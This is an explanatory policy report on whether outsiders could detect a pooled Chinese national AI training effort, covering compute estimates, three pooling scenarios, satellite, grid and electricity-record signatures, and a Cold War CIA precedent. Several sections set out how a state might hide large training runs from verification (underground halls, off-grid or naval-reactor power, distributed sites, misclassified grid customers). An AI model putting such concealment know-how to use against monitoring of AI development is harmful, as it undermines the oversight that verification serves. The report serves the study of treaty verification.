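# Observable signatures of a pooled Chinese national AI training effort

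## What pooling China's AI compute would mean

Companies train the most capable AI models on very large collections of specialised chips, which in China are spread across dozens of firms, telecom carriers and local authorities. "Compute" is the usual shorthand for the capacity of these chips, or for the total number of calculations that a training run uses. Pooling compute for a national training effort would mean that the Chinese state takes capacity that now serves many owners or users and devotes it to one training project under its own direction. Whether outsiders would notice such an effort matters to people who draft possible AI treaties and to people who argue that the United States has to race, because both groups must assume something about what Beijing could do unseen.

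Chinese officials already promote a form of pooling whose stated purpose is wide access to compute. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a survey of China's industrial policy for AI, describes an official programme, the national computing network, to combine resources across public and private data centres. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) mentions "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small firms. A single frontier project would do nearly the reverse, taking capacity from many users to give it to one. A Chinese document that mentions pooling may well refer only to the sharing programme. But the programme is hard to interpret, because the same cables and scheduling software could later serve a single project.

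### What a frontier training run needs

To train a model, chips process an enormous body of data, calculate at each step how the model's internal numbers should change, and exchange those corrections to keep every copy of the model in sync. Inference runs the finished model for its users, and one request usually needs only a small group of chips. Training therefore moves huge volumes of corrections between chips, while inference on text sends out little more than the text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes giving groups of 128 chips fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside, so that each group can still answer users but cannot efficiently join a large training run. The distinction is less clear in the later stages of training, when a model often produces great numbers of answers and learns from the graded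 results, because much of that work looks like inference.

Fast links are therefore as much a part of the machine as the chips. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) describes the SuperPoD sold by Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, which joins many computing units so tightly that they behave as one computer. The same article reports that JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads plan a cluster of 100,000 processors. The food delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

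A training run needs electricity and cooling. The largest AI sites use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a tracker from the research institute Epoch AI that uses satellite images and permits to estimate the size of such sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) notes that AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average. Their buildings therefore need unusually heavy cooling equipment. A run also needs researchers to design it and engineers to keep thousands of machines working together when some fail.

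The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs, and the speed of hardware in FLOP/s, so fewer chips can complete the same run if they train for longer. Hardware is commonly measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at full rated speed for 100 days would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ low-precision operations, though real runs fall well short of the rated speed. A quarter as many chips would take 400 days. Better methods also reduce the computation needed, so no fixed number of chips identifies a frontier project for long. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year, at which rate a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take roughly 1,000 in 2024.

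### From chips to megawatts

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts (MW), which scales to 120 MW for 100,000 chips. Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which gives 140 MW for 100,000 H100s at Nvidia's rating of 700 watts each. At a working figure of 130 MW, midway between the two, one gigawatt (1,000 MW) can power roughly 770,000 H100s.

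Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on Huawei's flagship campus in Inner Mongolia, estimates that the site held about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, on 170 MW of power for the computing equipment alone. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

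Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the power the hardware draws. On the central estimate, 100,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei hardware would need roughly 250 to 315 MW including overheads, about twice the H100 figure or slightly more. A gigawatt would power 320,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei hardware, compared with 770,000 H100s.

The gap with the newest American sites is wider still. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger does. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the same ratio from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis and concludes that a Chinese site with the same power as an American one would have about 40% of its compute. This helps outside observers, because a project confined to Chinese chips has to use more electricity than its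 computing power alone would suggest.

### Who holds the chips now

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total AI compute in 2026 at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Roughly 1.0 million of that is on chips abroad that Chinese users access over the internet, and the other 1.8 million or so is in China. A gigawatt of Huawei hardware would equal about a fifth of the compute in China.

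No single owner dominates China's compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centres in China, including ordinary ones as well as AI sites, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. State telecom carriers such as China Mobile and China Telecom own about a third. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, occupies roughly a fifth and rents nearly all of it. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are the other large private users, and at Horinger Huawei owns the chips itself. Local governments have also set up state-backed AI laboratories from Shanghai to Shenzhen, and *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide competition in which towns and counties are winning data-centre investment away from some major cities.

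Pooling compute changes who uses it, so the state could pool a great deal of compute without acquiring any. Ownership can therefore mislead, since one firm may own the building, another the chips, and a third may run its model on them. In Epoch AI's ownership data, the label "China" means that a company based there bought the chips, not that the government owns them, and the data do not cover who uses them.

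Several state bodies could plausibly be involved in such a project. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, is drafting a state data-centre plan whose relation to private sites remains unclear. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says it now monitors computing power nationwide, so it should know better than anyone where the capacity is. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how leadership on AI has shifted between agencies. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 national plan, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, became dominant during the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022.

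That crackdown is the best available guide to how much pressure Beijing can put on private firms. Regulators halted the stock-market debut of the payments company Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and in some cases state entities took board seats. But the crackdown is not a precedent for commandeering a company's computers, and it is unclear which agency would give such an order.

### Three ways to pool

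Case A is a new single campus of about one gigawatt, and almost everything about it is physical. Builders clear land, put up the halls, install cooling and backup generators and connect the site to the grid, and then the chips arrive. At Horinger, land clearing began in October 2023, the first AI building was running by June 2025 and three were running by August 2026. Case A would be four to five times as large as Horinger was then. Builders can go faster, since Everlyn and colleagues say Chinese firms routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under a year.

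In case A, the project's purpose and chain of command are recorded only in documents. Size alone does not reveal either, since China Mobile is building gigawatt-level parks. Gerke writes in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek, a private Chinese AI developer, also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of its own.

Case B links existing sites to train one model. This is called distributed training, and Google used it to train its early Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run that needs 100,000 H100s and divide it among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They suppose that the split might cost 30% more than a single site, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. A state could easily bear that extra cost.

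The physical change in case B is mostly fibre and network equipment, while halls, cooling and grid connections can stay as they are. On paper, one scheduler takes over machines from several operators, and their customers wait or go elsewhere. Spare machines may be hard to use this way. At an industry meeting in Shanghai in November 2026, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, said that surplus and shortage coexist, and Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) lists chip model, time of use and region among the mismatches. A training run has to keep all its machines synchronised, so idle chips of the wrong type in a distant province are not much help.

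In Case C, the state directs private clusters at their existing sites, which may require no construction. Suppose an internet company is training its own model on a cluster, and the state tells the company to train a different one. The chips, the building, the power supply and perhaps most of the staff stay the same. A contract or an instruction changes, along with the list of people who can log in and the software the machines run.

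Case C is still likely to cause some disturbance if the cluster previously handled customers' requests, because that work has to move to other machines. The industry ministry puts the utilisation of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4%, according to Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths*, so a large project could not run on idle machines alone. If no single cluster is big enough, the state has to link several, which makes it case B.

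### What an observer would want to know

Whether China is pooling its compute involves three questions, about capacity, use and decision, that need different evidence. The first is whether the chips exist in working data centres with enough power. The second is whether those chips serve one project. The third is whether the state has chosen to have such a project and put someone in charge of it. Scher and Thiergart distinguish sharply between capacity and use. They treat locating chips and checking what the chips do as separate problems with separate tools. They take state involvement for granted, so the decision hardly arises in their work, though it may be the hardest of the three for an outsider watching China to establish.

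The answers can differ in practice. DeepSeek's cluster, if the company builds it, would give one developer a great deal of capacity without requiring a state decision to pool compute. The national computing network is backed by a state decision and has plenty of capacity, but it serves many users. Beijing could also decide on a pooled project a year or more before any chips moved.

Analysts look for signatures, the observable traces an activity tends to leave, such as cooling towers on a roof or a jump in a region's power demand. Each search method has a detection floor, a facility size below which it no longer finds data centres reliably. Scher and Thiergart think a 6 MW site is probably below the floor for any search based on power use, which is why case B worries them.

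An observation that fits pooling may also have an innocent explanation. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the observation is if pooling is under way than if it is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives a new gigawatt campus an 80% chance of appearing within two years if Beijing is pooling compute and a 60% chance if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.3, so seeing the campus should barely change the analyst's estimate of whether pooling is under way. An order telling ByteDance to hand over its largest cluster would have a far higher ratio, but it might never leak.

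## The main views on whether outsiders would notice

A common picture of a Chinese national AI project comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story. In the scenario, China's leader decides in mid-2026 to catch up with the United States and starts to nationalise AI research. Over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent. The state sets up a Centralized Development Zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and guarded housing and offices. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone. By February 2027 the zone holds 2 million H100-equivalents and draws 2 gigawatts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimates that this is about a tenth of the world's AI compute, similar to the share held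 by one leading American developer.

The zone is case A at twice the size. It would be bigger still on real Chinese hardware, since 2 million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts. Readers tend to forget an earlier stage of the scenario, before the zone's chips arrive, when the companies first share ideas and then split tasks between their existing data centres, with one campus training a model and another running experiments. That stage resembles cases B and C, and an observer waiting for the big campus would miss it. The scenario also doesn't depend on hiding the zone. American officials know enough about DeepCent to order cyberattacks on it, and China cuts the zone's outside connections to protect it from sabotage.

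In China's official figures for September 2026, AI computing capacity is more dispersed. *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

### Too large to hide

People who doubt that Beijing could conceal a serious project point first to its physical scale. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents of Huawei hardware need at least 250 MW, which requires substations and cooling plant visible from above. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' statements and records could expose a hidden one. It also suggests using infrared images, social media posts and news reports, backed up by inspections of suspect sites. Scher and Thiergart add spies, whistleblowers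 and unintentional leaks.

The argument depends on the number of these methods. If four independent methods each had a 50% chance of missing a campus, all four would miss it only one time in sixteen. In China the methods would not be fully independent, because the same state influences the grid companies, the press and many of the builders. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that power monitoring needs the cooperation of utilities, which limits its use against an adversary.

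Independent analysts already follow Chinese sites closely. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an entry on a campus owned by the data-centre company VNET, estimates the campus's computing equipment at 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI can tell from satellite images that the ninth building has all its chillers and lacks only its roof, and expects it to be running by the end of 2026. As far as anyone knows, though, nobody was trying to hide that campus.

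A better precedent for a secret programme is China's construction of what appear to be missile silos, a large and highly sensitive project that failed to stay hidden. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* describes at least three vast fields, near Yumen, Hami and Ordos, that came to light in the summer of 2021. The builders had put shelters over the individual construction sites, but commercial satellites still recorded the progress of the work. Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied what the sites were for. A secret AI campus could be harder to identify, because little else looks like a silo field, whereas the campus would be one data centre among more than a thousand.

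### A determined state could hide it

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that a military complex under construction southwest of Beijing could hide a program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at roughly human level. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and the Financial Times has reported signs of underground construction. By comparison, Webster puts the campus that Meta plans in Richland Parish, Louisiana, at about 92 acres.

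He argues mostly that a command centre provides cover, because it justifies heavy security and gives Beijing an innocent explanation for anything outsiders notice. Satellites cannot image the underground halls, and a nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. He also thinks an AGI project would favour one enormous campus, because chips at distant sites lose time exchanging data.

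Webster acknowledges that little evidence supports this. In a review he calls preliminary and non-specialist, he found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the complex. He thinks it probably serves as a hardened command centre, whatever else it contains. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, says only that China "may be considering" a campus there.

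He adds that a covert programme would conceal the evidence. That is fair, but a fruitless search is still some evidence against one. If a hidden campus had a 50% chance of leaving no trace that outsiders could find, finding nothing would halve the odds that the campus exists. If the chance were 10%, finding nothing would cut the odds to a tenth of what they were.

The site also has the drawback that foreigners are already looking at it. Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center* cites satellite imagery of the complex from the international press and says military experts expect it to replace the army's Western Hills command centre. A gigawatt of computing gives off about a gigawatt of heat, enough to evaporate some 35,000 tonnes of water a day, which would be hard to mask with a lake for long. The digging would be easier to explain, because observers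 expect it at a command bunker. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends seismic monitoring for underground sites, but Scher and Thiergart caution that methods for finding underground works may not distinguish a data centre from other construction.

Spreading a project across many sites may hide it better than a bunker would. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, and *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate, probably an undercount, that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than that. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals draw power just as steadily. Webster's objection that distance slows training may also be weakening. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* summarises an October 2026 article by Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing. Liu cites tests in which training across sites 2,000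 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site. He is arguing for a national network that would make such training routine, and the result would help a frontier project only if it held for very large models.

A state might avoid the public grid by using naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, enough to power 100,000 H100s.

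The Washington Times (2025) reports that DeepSeek's competitive and apparently cheap model caught OpenAI unprepared, and that American companies also failed to anticipate later Chinese advances. But those companies misjudged what Chinese researchers could achieve, which is a different mistake from failing to notice a gigawatt campus.

### Whether the people involved would talk

A large secret project would have to hide its staff as well as its buildings. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether an AI company could keep its most important work secret. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over so much of AI research that capabilities grow extremely fast. The post is about companies and says little about China, but much of its reasoning also applies to a Chinese national project.

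It gives several motives for secrecy. A rival state that stole the system could quickly close the gap, and competitors who learned of the breakthrough might race harder. The company's own government might shut it down or nationalise it. A company that uses its best AI mainly for research also has less reason to sell it to the public.

The post takes seriously several objections to the idea that an intelligence explosion could happen in secret. Training may require contact with many customers, and investors want to see products. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out. The power and computing needs are hard to hide, and leaks become more likely as more people know. Overall, the post considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

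The most interesting reply is that secrecy would be easier to maintain with AI workers than with human staff. The post describes an imaginary secret North Korean weapons project whose researchers cannot leave, take frequent polygraph tests and suspect that the news they hear about other teams is fake. Such controls make human workers much less productive. They would have little effect on the productivity of AI workers, because managers can monitor everything an AI system does and erase its memory. A very small group of scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers, while other AI systems watched the remaining employees for leaks.

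This works only once AI can replace most researchers. Until then, a pooled project needs its engineers, and the objection about leaks still mostly applies. In China, the fear of nationalisation largely disappears, and so does the objection about fundraising, because the state would be paying.

A leak might not convince outsiders. According to the post, a researcher's public warning probably wouldn't persuade many people, because they have already heard so much exaggeration about AI. A commenter replies that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the system doing research or a large volume of internal correspondence.

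### Visible machines, unknown purpose

Some analysts expect that outsiders would see the data centres but not know what they were for. According to the same post, data centres serving consumer models and those running powerful internal agents would "look very similar". Most construction would also likely come before the intelligence explosion starts, so an observer who had tracked all of it could still miss the start of the explosion.

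Epoch AI's images are among the best evidence that outsiders can find large sites. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's admission that a perfect analysis of a data centre may still leave it "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use". Epoch AI was discussing the United States, where developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from larger companies and sometimes keep the arrangement secret. Chinese sites have the same split between owners and users.

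This view is hardest to answer in Case C, because the state hides nothing physical. Signals intelligence could look for network traffic typical of a large training run, as *How to Catch a GPU* describes. But if the cluster was already training its owner's model, the traffic might look much the same after the state took over.

An analyst might instead compare a company's computing capacity with what its customers appear to use. A large unexplained remainder would be suspicious. According to *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, this comparison would be very hard, since outsiders would need to know how much compute each model requires and how heavily people use it. A company could also serve its customers with small, efficient models and free most of its chips for something else, which would reduce the disruption to users that could otherwise reveal case C.

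The finished model might not reveal the effort to outsiders either. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, a very capable model from the American company Anthropic. Beijing could allow an ordinary release with little interference. It could give access to ministries first, then to trusted companies, and only later to consumers, in a limited form. Or it could keep the model a "black box" inside laboratories and ministries, in which case outsiders would hear only rumours.

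### No project to find

Other analysts think Beijing's desire to have AI used throughout the economy already explains the visible signs well. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 officials and engineers presented the national grid as a decades-long effort to make computing as easy to use as a light switch. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, uses the term "managed pluralism", which fits poorly with the idea of a single national laboratory.

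Webster himself leans this way. He finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a medium-term threat that calls for extreme measures. He argues that Chinese technologists have reason to keep quiet about AGI, because the party sees it as a possible source of rival power. He therefore offers his hiding place as a warning about what Beijing could do, and doubts that Beijing is doing it.

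The state of the laboratories also fits this reading. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, says Chinese developers still want more advanced chips but have reorganised their work around the shortage. One burden is the engineering time they spend adapting models to domestic chips. If Beijing were concentrating compute on one project, one might expect a favoured laboratory to have plenty of chips and the others to complain more sharply.

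Official forecasts that inference will dominate China's AI computing are weaker evidence against a national training project than they look, because the remaining capacity could easily accommodate one. According to 24 Chasa, Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development expects inference to account for 85% of AI computing. He also expects total AI capacity to rise from 2,592 exaflops in September 2026 to nearly 10,000 by 2030 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). If the 85% applies to 2030, the remaining 15% would be about 1,500 exaflops, more than half of the September 2026 total.

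A Jamestown Foundation analysis (2025) argues that Beijing has combined spreading AI and racing for AGI in a single state-directed project, rather than choosing between them. *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026) warns that the United States risks needless escalation if it overestimates China's AGI ambitions and being caught off guard if it underestimates China's strategic awareness.

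### Where the views part

The oldest disagreement is about whether a large effort would necessarily be visible to outsiders. The relevant evidence includes satellite images, electricity data, chip counts and the smallest effort each method can detect. One useful test would be to see how many of the large sites known from company announcements would have been found by a search made without those announcements. Visibility could easily be unavoidable in case A but not in case B, and then each side would be right about the case it has in mind.

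Outsiders need different evidence to judge how chips are being used than to judge how much capacity exists. They can learn something about use from traffic on fibre links, customers who suddenly lose their machines, the movements of researchers and the accounts of insiders, but mostly not from more satellite images.

People also read the same political signs in opposite ways. In October 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, called for an integrated national computing network. A week later, Ginger River Review reports, Xi Jinping visited the computing hub at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, praised its growth and warned against disorderly expansion. Liu's article appeared the same day in Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, and described computing power as a matter of national security. Analysts who expect mobilisation see a leader taking charge of a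 strategic resource, while those who expect diffusion see an infrastructure policy and a complaint about waste. Documents that gave one body authority over other organisations' chips, or put one project ahead of existing customers, would distinguish between the two readings.

The last dispute is over how much money, time and computing power would be lost to concealment. Measurements of distributed training bear directly on this. Scher and Thiergart assumed a 30% penalty, while the tests Liu cites imply about 2%. The cost of building underground halls and supplying them with private power matters too. If hiding would set a project back by a year or more, Beijing would have a strong reason to build in the open, so a search that found nothing would be fairly reassuring. The same result would be weak evidence about whether China is pooling its compute if concealment required few resources and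 little delay.

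## What electricity use and grid records can show

Electricity use is a direct test of the claim that a large project is too big to hide, because chips can't compute without power. A data centre's demand can also be unusually steady. Most loads rise and fall over the day as offices close and households cook dinner, but a cluster in the middle of a training run draws as much power at three in the morning as at noon.

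Figures from Zhongwei, a city in the Ningxia region with one of China's computing hubs, give an idea of how steady the hub's electricity load is. Gu's article on the city's power supply, *“瓦特”这样变“比特”*, relays a calculation by Jin Liang, a manager at the solar company that serves the hub. Jin puts the existing data centres at 105 MW and 0.74 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and a further 192 MW of new load at 1.55 TWh. If they drew their maximum power all year, the two loads would use 0.92 and 1.68 TWh, so by Jin's figures they average about 80% and 92% of their maximum.

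### What else draws power like this

Cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuous processes have similarly flat demand. Cryptocurrency mines are even more similar, because they also run halls of chips around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 mining sites in the United States, with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, ten times the load of case A. The average site is about 75 MW and the largest reach 500 MW, so a search of American utility records for large, steady customers would find many mines.

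China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, so an aluminium smelter would make better cover there. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 13.5 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 650,000 tonnes a year draws about a gigawatt continuously. Its electricity use would be hard to distinguish from case A's, but the smelter is easy to identify on the ground because ore has to come in and metal has to go out. Power records are therefore most useful for producing a list of candidates, which an analyst can shorten with other evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that a building that looks ordinary from above may still have an abnormal power draw.

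A closed smelter may make it harder to identify a data centre from power records than a running one does, because its grid connection remains and a data centre that moved in could draw the same power through the same lines. According to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026), power use in China's energy-intensive manufacturing fell year on year for three consecutive months up to October 2026, so connections like this may well be becoming available.

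### One gigawatt in the national figures

One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year amounts to 8.76 TWh. China used 10,368.2 TWh in 2025 (China Information News, 2026), so the campus in case A would account for less than 0.1% of national electricity use.

Ordinary causes such as weather change China's total electricity consumption by far more than a one-gigawatt AI campus would. The National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), the official release for October, puts that month's consumption at 870.9 TWh, of which such a campus would have used 0.74 TWh. Household use was 6.4% lower than a year before, mainly because October 2025 had been abnormally hot in the east and centre of the country. That drop was about 7.4 TWh, ten times the campus's use. Forecasts are also too imprecise to reveal a campus. In July the China Electricity Council, an industry association, predicted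 that consumption would grow by 5 to 6% in 2026, but it grew by 3.7% over the first ten months. Even against the low end of the forecast, the shortfall was about fifteen times what the campus would have used in that period.

The extra load would be easier to detect in a narrower category that the administration also publishes, "internet data services". Consumption in that category was 9.9 TWh in October, an average draw of about 13 GW, and Case A would add 7 or 8% to it. But the category had grown by 34.7% in a year, which means Chinese data centres had added more than 3 GW of average load. One more campus would speed up that growth a little, and nobody could tell from the national figure whether the extra load came from one site or many.

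The same series does show that data centres' electricity use depends little on the season. China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026) reports that they used 9.9 TWh in July, when the whole country used 1,040 TWh. By October, national consumption had fallen by 16%, but data centres still used 9.9 TWh. These figures don't rule out a gigawatt campus starting up in between, because chillers need less power in cooler weather, and a saving of a few percent across the sector could hide most of a new campus's consumption.

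### One gigawatt in a western prefecture

Locally, the same load is very large. China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026) puts the load of Zhongwei's entire cloud computing industry at 313.5 MW in May 2026, after doubling in a year. Case A's load would be more than three times that.

Qingyang, a prefecture of 2.1 million people in Gansu province, hosts another hub. The Qingyang Bureau of Statistics' *庆阳市2024年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2025), its yearly statistical report, lists 4.6 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2024, nearly double the year before. Just over 2 GW of that was thermal, the only large source that can run in any weather. Qingyang's wind farms generated about 3.9 TWh in 2024. The campus would use more than twice that each year, and on a still night it would need half of the prefecture's thermal capacity.

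The report contains no figure for Qingyang's total electricity consumption. A crude estimate, assuming Qingyang uses as much total power per person as China as a whole, is about 16 TWh a year. Case A would raise that by more than half. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since Qingyang is poorer than average but has oil fields and coal mines. Under any plausible estimate, the people who run the local grid would know about the campus long before it opened.

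A foreign analyst could also compare the load with the computing capacity that local officials say they are building. *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026) reports that Qingyang passed 100,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 and expected more than 150,000 in 2026 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). Zhongwei had 130,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. At Zhongwei's ratio of power to computing, Qingyang's extra 50,000 petaflops would need something like 120 MW. This estimate is very rough because the two cities may count petaflops differently. But if local demand rose by a gigawatt in 2026, the announced expansion would explain only about an eighth of the increase.

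### What China publishes, and when

China publishes national electricity figures within weeks. The energy administration released October's numbers on 23 November and the 2025 total on 17 January 2026, as Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) reports. The monthly release divides consumption by type of customer, not by place, so the campus's use would be counted in a category that doesn't show its location.

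Provincial figures tend not to break electricity use down by category. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (2026) came out in late May, five months after the end of the year it covers. It gives the city's consumption (208.9 TWh), its summer and winter peaks, and the amount it imported from elsewhere. Shanghai's use grew by about 10.5 TWh that year, so a new gigawatt campus would have equalled most of the growth. An increase that large should draw a careful reader's attention, though they might first attribute it to a hot summer or a new car factory. Coverage below the provincial level is patchy. For example, the total for Qingyang is missing.

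The most useful figure would be monthly electricity consumption by data centres in each prefecture. Grid companies must have something close to it, because they bill the customers.

Beijing can also change what it publishes. Recently it has published more detail on data centres. Huanqiu's *年用电量首超10万亿度 展现中国经济发展活力*, on the annual figures for 2025, gives only a growth rate of 17.0% for information transmission, software and IT services combined, whereas the monthly releases of 2026 give kilowatt-hours for internet data services alone. If that series stopped, its absence would be a weak signature, since governments drop statistics for many reasons. Misclassification would be harder to notice, because a grid company could record the campus as a factory or a military customer without changing the published total.

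Economists have compared China's reported GDP growth with its energy consumption and suspected that officials exaggerated the growth, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Such comparisons work on whole economies, where the discrepancy can be many gigawatts. For finding a single data centre, Wasil and colleagues suggest using grid data obtained by spies, or devices that measure activity on the grid. They expect these measurements to be coarse and perhaps good enough only to detect large violations. Even a perfect measurement of a data centre's electricity use would leave its computing power uncertain by a factor of about two, depending on whether the chips are Nvidia's or Huawei's.

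### New lines, and power that bypasses the grid

Consumption figures describe a campus that is already running, but the equipment that feeds it is built earlier. Zhang Guoping, an official at Ningxia's development and reform commission, told Gu that planners in Zhongwei forecast the data centres' demand year by year and build lines and substations somewhat ahead of it. Approvals and tenders for that equipment could therefore warn outsiders before the chips arrive. These records show the location and size of a project but only sometimes the customer, since a substation for an "industrial park" could serve almost anyone.

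Some of the new lines are separate from the ordinary grid. Four 110-kilovolt lines and two switching stations connect a 500 MW solar plant directly to the data centres in Zhongwei's data-centre park, five kilometres away. This power need not pass through the grid company's substations, so someone with only the company's sales records could miss it. Similar schemes are spreading. China Electronics News (2026) describes a 2 GW wind and solar base that directly supplies China Mobile's park in Qingyang, and Huanqiu's *算电协同成为业界关注热词,多地布局绿电直连重点项目* (2026) mentions projects in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou.

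Data centres with a "direct" power supply often still draw on the public grid, so the arrangement hides less of their electricity use than the name suggests. In Zhongwei, only the new data centres get solar power over dedicated lines, and when the sun is down they switch to wind power delivered through the public grid. The older ones sign a contract with the wind farm and use the lines they already had, so their load is on the grid at all hours.

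Generating power off the grid seems a relatively straightforward way to defeat monitoring for a site that uses a few megawatts, but the numbers from Zhongwei suggest that this isn't true for a gigawatt. *How to Catch a GPU* considers it relatively straightforward at any scale. The solar plant at Zhongwei and its companion wind farms, 2 GW in all, should produce about 4.14 TWh a year. Case A would need twice as much, from more than 4 GW of panels and turbines, plus storage or a backup plant for windless nights. The campus would no longer appear in the sales records, but satellite images would show a solar farm the size of a city next to it.

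Wasil and colleagues list placing the data centre inside a power plant as one way to evade energy monitoring. At a large plant this could work fairly well, because outsiders expect heavy cables and waste heat there. But a coal plant burns about 300 grams of standard coal for each kilowatt-hour it supplies, so powering the campus would take some 2.6 million tonnes a year. Somebody comparing the plant's fuel deliveries with its electricity sales might notice the discrepancy.

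### The Urals photograph

In the late 1950s, CIA analysts measured the power supply of secret plants on a grid that its owner treated as classified. *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's 1967 article in the agency's in-house journal, describes how they did it.

Henry Lowenhaupt worked in the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division, which wanted to know how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making. A plant's output of this material is proportional to the electricity it uses, so a good estimate of the electricity would give a good estimate of the output. Three sites in the Urals mattered most: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. Soviet censors checked everything published about electricity in the region, and the authorities severely restricted travel. The CIA's only serious descriptions of the whole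 power network were two reports written for the German general staff in 1944. Some managers doubted that anyone could produce a reliable estimate.

In August 1958 Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves showed him a photograph of the control room of the Urals power system in Sverdlovsk, from the July issue of the Soviet picture magazine *Ogonëk*. A diagram of the network ran across the control room wall. Reeves had once run Boston's electricity supply from a similar room. Tape covered the names and meters on the diagram, the photograph cut off its edges, and neither man knew what the symbols meant. Reeves thought the diagram was unreadable, but Lowenhaupt kept pestering him about it.

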